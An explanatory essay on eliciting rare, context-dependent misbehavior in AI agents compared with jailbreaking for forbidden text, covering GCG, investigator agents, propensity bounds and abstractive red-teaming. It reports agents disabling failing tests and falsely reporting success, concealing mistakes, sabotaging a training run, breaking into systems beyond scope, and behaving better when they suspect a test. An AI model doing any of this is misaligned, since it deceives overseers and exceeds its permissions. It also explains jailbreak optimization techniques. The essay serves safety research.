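# Why rare, context-dependent misbehavior is harder to elicit than forbidden text

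## Forbidden text and context-dependent misbehavior

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which teaches it the patterns of human language. They then train it further with feedback and reward signals that favor the answers people prefer. This later training also teaches it to refuse some requests. Each reply is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

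An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a code repository. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats, often with no human turn in between. The full record of a run is called its trajectory, and it consists of the messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. A trajectory can cover a day of work and be much longer than a chat exchange, which usually fits on a screen.

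Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail in order to find its failures before others encounter them. One red-teaming tool is the jailbreak, an input designed to make a model produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output or trajectory shows the bad behavior.

### Red-teaming for text

Early red-teaming of language models looked for offensive and dangerous text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write test questions for another. They prompted it with the opening of a "List of questions to ask someone", collected half a million distinct questions, and put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A classifier, a smaller model trained to spot offensive replies, flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%. When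 the researchers trained the question-writer to provoke offensive replies, the rate passed 40%. By then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible so often drew an offensive reply. Some harms could be detected with a short pattern-matching script, which found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used people instead in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They instructed 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers produced 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of catching a bad answer. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic,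 where the team worked, mapped the attacks' themes in a summary memo, from profane jokes and insults to identity theft and drug smuggling.

Current jailbreak testing still uses the same design, on a larger scale. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one model generates or transforms the attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges whether the response counts as a jailbreak. The benchmark measures how often, and under which disguises, the target produces content it should refuse.

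### Why testers now look at conduct

A chatbot can do harm through the text it produces, while an agent can also delete files, spend money or break into a server. Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, therefore describe red-teaming as moving from harmful text toward harmful actions. They also warn that testers cannot judge how safe a model's actions are from the results of text-only jailbreaks.

Developers learned something similar about training. *Teaching Claude why* traces misbehavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to their alignment training, nearly all of which was chat without tool use. That training had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but it was not enough once the models were used as agents.

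These failures are called misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a misaligned system as one whose behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. This definition is broad enough to include simple misunderstandings. The more worrying cases involve propensity, meaning how likely a model is to do something of its own accord, rather than whether it can. For example, a model may be able to write a fraudulent report but never do so unprompted.

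Ordinary monitoring catches some of these cases, but only when the right situation arises. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives three reasons to actively search for failures: some consequential ones may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, some may need conditions that existing evaluations do not cover, and some are too harmful to wait for. The company therefore gives auditor agents a large amount of compute to alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds, and adapt the next attempt.

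Such failures are context-dependent misbehavior: unwanted conduct that a model shows only in some situations and that nobody asked it for.

### A recipe and a failing test

In the first of two hypothetical cases, a user asks a chat model for a forbidden recipe, such as one for a dangerous chemical, and the model's developer has trained it to refuse.

In the other, a company gives a coding agent a large piece of software to repair. The software comes with tests that check whether the code does what it should. Usually the agent fixes what it can and reports what it can't. But when it is hours into the task, its reward depends on every test passing, and no one will review the work, it disables a test that still fails and reports that everything passes.

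No published incident matches the second case exactly, though its parts have appeared separately. OpenAI reports that its auditing caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress. During training, many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes from the user, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

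### Five differences

A user who asks for a forbidden recipe wants the model to provide it, although the model is supposed to refuse, whereas nobody wants a coding agent to hide a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between "harmful compliance", where a model goes along with a harmful request, and "agentic misalignment", where it acts on a motivation of its own against instructions. Both appeared in the paper's simulations. GPT-5.5 removed the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to a startup founder because he told it to. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in charge of a training run it had objected to, replaced a key input file with one full of zeros and reported that the run had succeeded.

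A tester who wants the recipe can ask for it, disguise the request, or insist. But if a tester asks the coding agent to hide a failing test and it complies, the tester has measured obedience and learned almost nothing about what the agent does unasked.

**What success looks like.** A judge can tell from the reply whether the model gave the recipe, though there may be some argument over whether it would work. Some attacks make judging easier by aiming at a target string, a fixed piece of text whose appearance in the output counts as success. Judging the coding agent takes much more reading. Programmers often disable tests for good reasons, and an agent that does so and mentions it in its report has arguably behaved well, so the judge has to consider the edit and the report together.

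In the sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 trials. It kept quiet in 11 of them and told the team what it had done in the other eight. A judge who looked only at the tampering would have grouped these two rather different kinds of conduct together.

Trying to elicit context-dependent misbehavior can take much longer than trying to elicit forbidden text. The crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues hired could finish at least ten conversations an hour, or one every six minutes or less, and most earned under two dollars per conversation. In a 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Ten runs of that length, one after another, would take more than four days,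 plus the time needed to build the environment.

The gap is sometimes narrower, because testers can do runs in parallel and can sometimes write the history in advance. Lynch and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) stating that it had already worked on the project for two months, and supplied matching old messages. They collected 240 runs of this scenario across twelve models. However, a model that has only read about two months of work may behave differently from one that has done it.

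People often confuse two measures of how common a behavior is. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to a fixed input shows the behavior. The base rate is the share of runs, over a stated distribution of situations, that show the behavior. For the casual questions that Perez's team generated, the base rate of offensive replies was 3.7%, so a tester could expect about one failure in every 27 questions.

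Nobody has a comparable figure for serious misbehavior by agents. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a comparable rate, because the pool mixed cybersecurity exercises with training environments and much else, and presumably most of those runs offered no opportunity for a break-in. OpenAI similarly said that it does not regard the six incidents it disclosed in September 2026 as reflecting how often misalignment occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

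Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had misbehaved. In the copy, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. So a behavior can be extremely rare across everything a model does but happen most of the time in the one situation that brings it out. Here the situation was rare, and a tester who had thought of it would have needed only a handful of runs to see the behavior.

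Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It hardly matters for the recipe, since a working recipe printed during a test is the same one a criminal would get. But it may decide the result for the coding agent, because the agent misbehaves only when no one will review its work, and a test is a kind of review. In its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic found that its model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested and more when it said the situation was real.

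### Duration, incentive and rare situations

A trigger condition is a feature of a situation, or a combination of features, under which misbehavior appears. It can arise without anyone planting it. Three kinds are common, and each requires something different from a tester.

The most obvious contextual factor is duration. A long-horizon task is one that an agent works on through many steps, over hours or days, and a longer run gives it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that its models were worse at remembering instructions late in long runs. Some failures can happen only in a long run. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when an agent's record outgrows that limit, the agent writes a summary and continues from there. The instructions to conceal mistakes that IT-Online describes were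 in these summaries, so a test that ends before the first summary cannot find them.

Incentives can lead a model to misbehave within minutes. In another of OpenAI's disclosures, also in IT-Online, a user asked a model for a list of large lakes. The model found the right answer with a short program, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet, without asking, to have something to cite. The request was short and ordinary, but the instructions rewarded an answer that looked sourced.

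Rare situations are harder to plan for because the tester has to imagine them. In the exercises behind the Claude break-ins, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it with access. Anthropic had never tested models in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It concedes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

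These conditions can occur together. The Claude runs were long, had a prize to capture, and took place in a setting that nobody had meant to create. The coding agent also works for hours, is rewarded for passing, and, unusually, has no reviewer. If it hides the test only when all three conditions hold, it won't do so in a long task with a reviewer or a short task without one. A tester could try each condition separately, find nothing each time, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent is honest.

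### The claim to test

All this suggests that rare, context-dependent misbehavior is harder to elicit than forbidden text. To elicit a behavior is to find an input or situation in which a model shows it. With this kind of misbehavior, the tester has no fixed output to aim for, has to find the right situation before counting how often the misbehavior occurs, and needs more resources for each attempt. The claim is plausible, but it compares two broad categories, and some cases in each don't fit it neatly.

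Some forbidden text is hard to elicit. Even in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew larger. Reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task, can be easy to find. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gives reward hacking rates from the AI safety startup Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 62.8%, a tester would expect to see the behavior within the first two runs. If context-dependent misbehavior is harder to elicit than forbidden text, that must be because the tester doesn't yet know the condition that triggers it or can't easily reproduce it. The difficulty should shrink once the tester has that condition.

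## Defining success when there is no target string

A tester who wants forbidden text can often write down its first words in advance. A model that complies with a request, unlike one that refuses, tends to open with something like "Sure, here is a tutorial". In 2023 Zou and colleagues used this pattern in a jailbreak method called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG adds extra tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, to the end of a harmful request and swaps them for others until the model is likely to begin its reply with the compliant opening.

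### A score for every failed attempt

Call the request *x*, the added suffix *s* and the desired opening *y*, which has *n* tokens. The search looks for the suffix that makes the opening most probable:

$$\max_s \; \log p(y \mid x, s) \;=\; \max_s \; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token, given everything before it. The logarithm turns a product of small probabilities into a sum. The score is at most zero, and a score of zero would mean the model is certain to begin this way.

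This is useful because two refusals can get different scores. Suppose one suffix gives the opening a one in a million chance, and swapping a single token raises that to one in 100,000. A person reading the replies would almost certainly see a refusal both times, but the score rises from −13.8 to −11.5, so the search keeps the swap and tries another. With access to the model's parameters, the search can also choose swaps using a gradient, which estimates how much each possible swap would change the score.

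GCG's suffixes are often gibberish, which makes them easy to detect, and every new target needs a new search. Some later methods produce readable prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such prompts for any target. For harmful requests, they kept the affirmative opening as the goal.

An agreeable opening is only a stand-in for the forbidden text, so they also had to add two checks. They required that the model not stop right after the opening, and they had a second model judge whether the rest was harmful. One of the examples they gave this judge is a reply that cheerfully agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then describes how to bake a cake, which gets 2 out of 10.

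Forbidden text doesn't always give testers a useful score to guide their search. Some testers train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is a judge's grade of each reply. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly every early prompt is then refused and earns zero, so the attacker can't learn which prompts came closer. Forbidden text is therefore the easy case only if the tester can measure the probability of a reply that the model didn't give.

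### What a tester can write down for the coding agent

The tester of the coding agent from the previous section, which disables a failing test and reports that everything passes, could try the same trick. She could write out the bad trajectory in advance: the agent opens the test file, adds a line that skips the test, and reports success. But the agent could just as well delete the test, loosen the comparison inside it, or write code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. It could word each of these in countless ways. The tester cares about the total chance of misbehavior, which adds them all up:

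$$p(S \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x)$$

Now *x* is the situation, *y* is a trajectory, and *S* is the set of all trajectories that count as misbehavior. A target string is only one tiny term of this sum. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and has a 90% chance of choosing each one, the chance of that exact trajectory is about one in 10<sup>458</sup>. EleutherAI, an AI research group, had a similar problem when it tried to estimate very low rates of reward hacking, because a great many different strings count as hacks.

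Misconduct can consist of disabling a test and then leaving that out of a report, possibly hours later. Looking for either step alone doesn't help much, because skipped tests and the sentence "all tests pass" also turn up in honest work.

The tester gives the whole trajectory to a judge, and the judge usually answers "no". That answer doesn't distinguish a run in which the agent drafted a misleading report and then decided against it from one in which it never met a failing test, so the tester can't tell which run to build on. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) consider this normal, because an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, and there are no intermediate results to guide a search. They add that testers can design a measure of closeness, but must do so carefully and separately for each behavior.

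### Rubrics, partial credit and step scores

The usual substitute is a rubric, a written description of the behavior that a judge uses to grade each run. Anthropic's Bloom, a tool that generates test scenarios automatically, grades runs out of ten for the presence of a behavior. Its elicitation rate is the share of runs that score at least 7. Grades below 7 are still useful, since a run that scores 5 looks more promising than one that scores 1.

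A score of 5 doesn't show how promising an attempt is, because it may mean that the response contains a mild form of the behavior or only that the judge wasn't sure. In either case, a small change to the situation might not produce a 9.

Partial credit has a similar problem. A tester might give the coding agent one point for considering a shortcut, three for disabling a test and ten for hiding that it did so. A search guided by these points will find situations in which the agent disables tests. It may then get stuck with an agent that disables tests freely but always reports it. That honest agent earns more points than one that never touches the tests but would lie about some other failure.

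Li and colleagues found a way to get a graded score from a yes-or-no judge. When the judge is a language model, the tester can use the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than just its answer. A reply with a 2% chance of "yes" then scores higher than one with a 0.1% chance, even though the judge would normally output "no" for both. This score is finer, but it measures the judge's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how close the target model came to misbehaving.

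Testers can also score every step rather than only the final result. Developers already do this for reasoning with process reward models, which give feedback throughout a long problem. *EST-PRM* (2026) changed the structure of reasoning traces in ways that should not have affected their grades, and found these models highly sensitive to the changes. The paper did not test misconduct, which is probably harder to grade this way because each of the coding agent's steps may be acceptable in isolation.

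### What a search does to a faulty judge

A judge that works well on ordinary transcripts can fail badly once a search optimizes against it, because the search keeps whatever scores highly, including replies that the judge overrates.

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *WeirdChat* while searching for unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their first judge for self-harm counted "applying ice to skin" as a harmful recommendation, so the search found replies of that kind. They fixed their rubrics, which were lists of yes-or-no questions, largely by hand. A person read the transcripts the search had found and labeled whether each one really showed the behavior. Where the judge disagreed, a language model rewrote the rubric, and the team repeated this until judge and person agreed consistently.

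Even an exact rule can count nonsense as a success. Xun and colleagues defined profanity as the appearance of one particular swear word, so their judge could not misclassify a response. They then tried steering, which pushes a model toward a behavior by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. When they asked the steered model what "get sandbagged" means, one of its answers was a jumble of broken words with the swear word near the beginning. It counted as a success, although the unsteered model would almost never write it.

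For the coding agent, a search could exploit a careless rubric by finding situations where disabling a test is the right thing to do. If the instructions say that a test is obsolete, the agent may skip it without mentioning it. A judge who looks for skipped tests that the report leaves out would count this as misbehavior. When the real behavior is rare, a few such false positives can outnumber the true cases.

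### How investigator agents do without a string

All this makes the lack of a target string seem like a serious handicap. The best direct test comes from Li and colleagues, who used much the same method with and without a target string.

Their investigator is a language model that receives a description of a reply and writes a prompt to make a target model produce it. In most experiments the target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. In string elicitation the target has to produce a given text exactly, while in rubric elicitation its reply has to satisfy a description, such as "supports the claim that matadors wave red capes because red angers bulls".

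The training exploits the fact that getting a reply to a prompt is far easier than finding a prompt that produces a given reply. Li and colleagues took about 110,000 opening messages from real chat logs, recorded the target's replies, and trained the investigator to predict each message from its reply. After this supervised training, the investigator could write prompts on roughly the right topic, but they rarely made the target produce an exact string.

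Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for the same target reply, and the researchers compared them in pairs by how probable each one made that reply. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the investigator to favor the better prompt in each pair. This worked so well that some investigators learned to do little except tell the target to repeat the text. The last stage, based on Frank-Wolfe optimization, therefore penalized prompts that earlier rounds would already have written, which pushed each new round toward a different strategy.

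The whole procedure aims to maximize a sum of three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta_1 H \;-\; \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_m(x)\big]$$

The first term is GCG's score again, where *p<sub>m</sub>* is the target model's probabilities, *x* is the investigator's prompt and *y* is the desired reply. *H* is the entropy of the prompts, which measures their variety. The final term penalizes prompts to which the target model assigns low probability, such as gibberish. The two β weights set how much variety and fluency count.

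For rubrics, the researchers added a first step of training a model to write a reply that would satisfy the rubric. They then trained the investigator to elicit that reply as though it were a target string. In the matador example, the investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama answered that the cape's color and movement stimulate the animal's instinct to charge.

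For each target the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the success rates below count the best of them.

| What the investigator had to elicit | Supervised training only | With preference training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 574 harmful strings | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| 50 harmful requests, by their affirmative opening | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| 3,600 common misconceptions, by rubric | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
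| 3,804 signs of mental disorder, by rubric | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues report that the preference-trained investigator scored 100% on the harmful requests. They list GCG at 57% on strings and 56% on requests, but those scores come from an older Llama model and a different split of the data, so they aren't directly comparable with the investigator's. An earlier set of attacks also reached 100% on the requests, with longer prompts.

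Both kinds of elicitation passed 80%, which suggests that testers don't need to know a target string in advance. They can have a model write one, and that step seems to matter. When Li and colleagues skipped it and trained the investigator directly on the judge's score, the investigator did no better than with supervised training alone. With the written reply as an intermediate step, the judge's typical probability of a "yes" rose from about 32% to about 50%.

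The table also gives a reason not to make too much of this. For harmful strings, optimizing against the target raised success from 2.6% to 98.8%. For misconceptions, it added only two to four percentage points, because the behaviors were so common that an investigator that had never received a reward already succeeded on more than four in five. If all the misconceptions were equally hard and the 25 attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 85%. Neither assumption is likely to be true, but the figure gives an idea of how low the success rate per attempt could be.

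Some of the disorders were hardly spontaneous either. One investigator asked the model to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who struggles to let go of things. If the model complies, this shows little more than that it can follow a writing prompt.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single prompts with single replies. A model can write a plausible answer about matadors in advance, and the target can then give roughly that answer. It is much less clear that anyone could write the coding agent's trajectory in advance, because half of it is tool output. They also report some reward hacking against their judges.

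Some behaviors are hard to find even when there is a target string. Xun and colleagues chose behaviors that a short pattern-matching rule can detect, such as mentioning goblins or slipping a Chinese character into an English answer. They fixed the prompt and asked how efficiently a tester could collect examples in the forms that the model would naturally produce. The behaviors appeared in between one in ten and one in 100,000 replies. No method was both efficient and faithful to the model's natural behavior. Writing special instructions for the model was efficient but produced unnatural examples, while training on real examples caught up only after about a million model calls. So rarity can be an obstacle even when success is easy to define, at least if the tester wants to see the behavior as it naturally occurs.

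### When almost any output is possible

The near-perfect score on harmful strings raises the opposite worry, that a model can output the target string without misbehaving. Many of the strings are threats, such as a promise to hack someone's account. The investigator's most successful prompts mostly instruct the target to answer everything with the given sentence and nothing else. A model that prints a threat under such an instruction is reciting a line, as an actor would, and hasn't threatened anyone.

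The search seems able to force nearly any output. Even an investigator with one billion parameters elicited 100% of the harmful strings from a target eight times its size. Attackers with access to a model's internals have more freedom still, because they can directly set the numbers that represent each input token instead of having to find matching words. Newer or larger models may resist better. When Li and colleagues tried the prompts they had found for Llama on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they elicited at most 12% of the harmful strings. But they hadn't trained the investigator against either model, so a dedicated search would presumably have done better.

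It is hard to show that an agent is safe if safety means that no input makes it misbehave. Probably no current language model meets this natural definition, and the definition can't distinguish an honest agent from a treacherous one.

The definition is appealing because it makes the tester's problem concrete. Suppose an agent behaves well in context A but would slip a security hole into the code it writes in a related context B. The tester knows A and wants a method that finds B. She can easily check a候candidate context by running the agent in it and reading what it does. In a sense the model already contains the information, because the same parameters produce its behavior in both contexts. An honest model that knew about B could tell her, but a model that behaves well in A only to reach B would not.

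A method that reliably found B would be very valuable. For example, if one model monitors another for attacks, the method could reveal the inputs on which the monitor would deliberately fail to report one. It would also require less of the tester than reading a model's beliefs from its internals, since she only has to recognize bad conduct when she sees it. But a search for any input that leads to bad conduct will return a jailbreak, because jailbreaks are the easiest such inputs to find, and the tester already knew that the agent could be forced to misbehave.

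### Ruling out jailbreaks

One way to repair the definition is to ignore isolated bad outputs and count only misbehavior that persists. A model forced to print a particular sentence typically goes back to being helpful afterward. Serious misbehavior would continue, with each bad step leading to another, as it would have to in any plan that takes many actions.

This helps with parroted threats, but not with a strong jailbreak that persuades a model to play a criminal for the rest of the conversation. The resulting conduct is sustained and may do real damage, so a developer should care about it. But the same model might never behave that way without the jailbreak. No condition on the output can distinguish misbehavior caused by a jailbreak from misbehavior the model produces by itself, because the outputs may be identical.

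The success condition therefore has to cover the input as well. The tester wants to measure the agent's propensity to misbehave, so she needs inputs that nobody designed to make it misbehave.

A simple version would admit only plausible text. Testers can measure plausibility with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and a perplexity limit would exclude GCG's gibberish. Fluency alone isn't enough, since Li and colleagues' investigators still produced plain orders to repeat the target text even though their objective included a fluency term. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that optimizing prompts yields strings real users are unlikely to type, and they search for categories of ordinary queries instead.

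A more careful version states where the inputs come from. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the quantity of interest as

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

where *D* is a distribution of inputs, *M* is the model and *C* is a check that returns 1 if the output shows the behavior. This is the base rate. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise fixes an explicit distribution of prompts and estimates how probable severe behavior is under it.

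With such a distribution, the tester no longer has to ban jailbreaks, because they count only as often as they occur. Suppose an order to repeat a threat works 99% of the time but makes up one prompt in a billion, while an ordinary question draws a threat 1% of the time and makes up one prompt in 10,000. The ordinary question then produces about a thousand times as many threats. Xun and colleagues also suggest using the distribution for search. If a second model plays the user, a tester could in principle sample conversations that are both likely and bad, and see which prompts led to the bad behavior.

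But somebody has to choose *D*. For a chatbot, chat logs are a reasonable start. For the coding agent, *D* would have to reflect how often a task runs for hours, how often the reward depends on every test, and how often no one reviews the work. Few testers could even guess these numbers. Real users also include people who write jailbreaks, so a realistic *D* contains some jailbreak attempts.

### Propensity bounds

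Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems, has tried to search for behavior that matches a plain-language description. The lab's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes its propensity bound, or PRBO, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies match such a description. Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts. These agents found ordinary-seeming messages that led open-weight models to encourage self-harm.

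The bound deals with the judge's endless "no" by bringing in a second model *q*, a version of the target that misbehaves more readily. The tester samples a reply from *q*, has it graded, and then corrects for the fact that the wrong model wrote it. As Burzyński and colleagues set out the reward, it adds the log-probability of the reply under the original model *p* and subtracts its log-probability under *q*. By a standard result, Jensen's inequality, the average of this reward can't exceed a quantity that depends on the original model alone:

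$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\lambda J(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[e^{\lambda J(x,y)}\big]$$

*J* is the judge's grade and λ sets how much it counts. The right-hand side is large when the original model's replies tend to get high grades, so a prompt can't get a high average reward merely because *q* behaves terribly. If *q* gives a reply a one-in-ten chance and the original model gives it one in 10,000, the correction subtracts 6.9. That penalty shrinks as the prompt makes the reply more likely under the original model. The tester again gets a graded score, much as with GCG, but without having to choose one target string.

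A high bound shows that the prompt brings out the behavior, but a low bound may only mean that *q* was a poor choice.

More importantly, the formula doesn't account for whether the prompt is realistic. An order to repeat a harmful sentence would score very well, since both models would obey it and the correction would be close to zero. The tester has to restrict the prompts to realistic ones separately, and that restriction is more important than the formula for learning about propensity.

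It is also hard to judge whether a prompt invited the misbehavior. Chowdhury and colleagues highlight an exchange in which a user asks a model called Inkling for the best way to clean grout, and the model recommends baking soda and then a "slow, intimate session". The user didn't ask for that, but the message, which an automated search produced, dwells on being on hands and knees and getting so dirty. A real person could send this message, but it also looks a lot like a nudge toward that reply.

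The same doubt would arise for the coding agent. Testers should clearly exclude an instruction to hide failures. They should allow a note that the release depends on every test passing, since managers write such notes. Reasonable testers could disagree about a note saying that the company will collapse if a single test fails and that nobody will ever look at the code, and the agent's measured propensity would depend on whether they allowed it.

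Long tasks make the bound harder to use. If the original model gives each token a probability 10% lower than *q* does, the correction comes to about −21 over a reply of 200 tokens and about −1,050 over a trajectory of 10,000. Unless *q* stays extremely close to the original, the correction outweighs the grade. The tester also needs a coding agent that hides tests more readily than the original does, and access to both models' probabilities.

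In *Propensity Inference*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues instead study what makes unsanctioned behavior more or less frequent. They vary 12 features of the environment and estimate how much each one changes the model's behavior. A tester could apply this method to the coding agent by giving it the same repair job with and without a reviewer. Suppose it hid a failing test in 5% of the reviewed runs and 40% of the others. That difference would be far better evidence of its propensity than any single bad run, and the tester wouldn't have to decide exactly which inputs count as a push, as long as both versions of the job pushed equally hard. But she would find the difference only if she thought to vary whether there was a reviewer.

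## Searching for the situations that trigger misbehavior

A tester studying the coding agent can't try every combination of task length, reward, reviewer and countless other details. But the number of combinations can't be what makes the agent's misbehavior hard to elicit, because testers find jailbreaks without trying every prompt. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of only 20 tokens.

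### Density, near misses and transfer

The density of successes, meaning the share of options that work, matters more than the number of options. If one option in 27 works, a tester who picks at random needs about 27 tries on average, whether she has a thousand options or 10<sup>100</sup>. Perez and colleagues found roughly this density with their casual questions. A list of only 1,000 situations with a single trigger among them would be much harder to search.

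Feedback from near misses can make a search practical even when successful inputs are rare. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings, and a thief who tries them one by one needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, he would need at most 40. GCG's score gives similar feedback on partial progress, but the coding agent's tester usually gets no signal until all the conditions are right.

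A success is also more useful if it transfers. A disguise that gets one forbidden recipe out of a model may well work for the next recipe, so the tester may not have to find a new disguise for each request. Transfer between models is less reliable, as Li and colleagues found with their Llama prompts.

### Heavily defended models

Some chat models are so well defended that jailbreaking them also takes great effort. The effort depends heavily on the target. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which describes an automated system that writes some of its own attacks, reports a 69% success rate with 16 queries and about 19,000 tokens. The system's targets included open-weight models such as Llama-3 70B, and a current model with several layers of defense would presumably take far more queries and tokens.

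A good defense makes successful jailbreaks rarer and also removes the near misses, as in the searches that Burzyński and colleagues describe. The jailbreaker then has almost as little to guide the search as the coding agent's tester does.

A tester trying to elicit forbidden text still has some advantages over one looking for misbehavior in a coding agent. A failed prompt usually takes her seconds rather than hours, and a refusal shows that this way of disguising the request didn't work. An honest report from the coding agent may only mean that its tester chose the wrong situation.

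### Four conditions

Suppose the coding agent hides a failing test only when four conditions hold: it has worked for hours, its reward depends on every test, no one will review the work, and one of the tests is too hard for it to fix. The tester builds an environment in which each condition is either on or off, and tosses a coin for each one before every run. All four hold in

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

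of the runs, so she should reach the trigger within a few dozen. Adding eight irrelevant conditions would raise the number of combinations from 16 to 4,096, but the trigger would still hold in one of 16.

Most conditions can take many values. A task can last ten minutes or three days, and a review can be anything from a glance to a line-by-line check. If each of the four factors has ten values and the trigger requires one particular value of each, it holds in one of 10,000 random combinations. These odds depend heavily on how exact the trigger is. If any of three values were enough for each factor, the trigger would hold in about one run in 123.

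These figures assume that the tester listed the right factors. If every version of her environment includes a reviewer, because she never thought to remove one, the trigger never holds and more runs won't help. If her environment happens never to include a reviewer, the on-or-off version of the trigger will come up in one run in eight, but she might not realize that the reviewer's absence is part of it.

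The list therefore matters more than the number of runs. One way to improve it is to build it from what real users do.

### Searching categories of ordinary queries

Rahn and colleagues search for categories of ordinary queries that trigger misbehavior in chat models, a method called abstractive red-teaming. A category is a combination of attributes, such as "The query is in Chinese" and "The query asks about family roles." If many different queries in a category get bad replies, the exact wording probably isn't responsible, and real users are likely to encounter the same problem.

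They started from 1.4 million user queries in public datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query with ten attributes covering its tone, style, content and formatting. They used these descriptions to train two small language models. The category generator writes categories like those in the data, and the query generator writes realistic queries for a given category.

They then needed a way to score a category. For each principle the target should follow, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", they trained a reward model that gives a higher score to a worse reply. To score a category *c*, they sample 16 queries *x<sub>i</sub>* from it, collect the target's replies *y<sub>i</sub>*, and take the average:

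$$R(c) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} r(x_i, y_i)$$

A search for high scores will quickly find categories in which users ask for sexist jokes. A filter model therefore estimates how innocent each query is, and any query rated below a chosen threshold gets the lowest possible score, whatever the reply. The tester can move the threshold to control how much provocation to allow, which was the unsolved problem with the notes to the coding agent.

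Rahn and colleagues use two search algorithms. One of them, Category-Level RL, uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to propose categories that score highly. The query generator doesn't change during this training, so it can't learn to write strange queries that happen to make the target misbehave.

Query-Category Iteration searches for bad behavior without training a model. It keeps a pool of the five worst exchanges found so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes what their queries have in common. The algorithm then samples new queries from this description, from versions of it with some attributes removed, and from random categories, and updates the pool. Removing attributes helps show which ones matter. If queries about prison survival tools still draw bad replies when they no longer ask for a numbered list, the list was probably irrelevant. Each search soon settles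 near where it started, so the researchers ran 15 in parallel.

As a baseline they sampled random categories, which Rahn and colleagues liken to simulating a deployment. Every method could send the target 102,400 queries. These are the average scores of the best category that each method found for the principle against supporting illegal behavior:

| Target model | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
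|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −2.26 | 2.15 | 0.41 |
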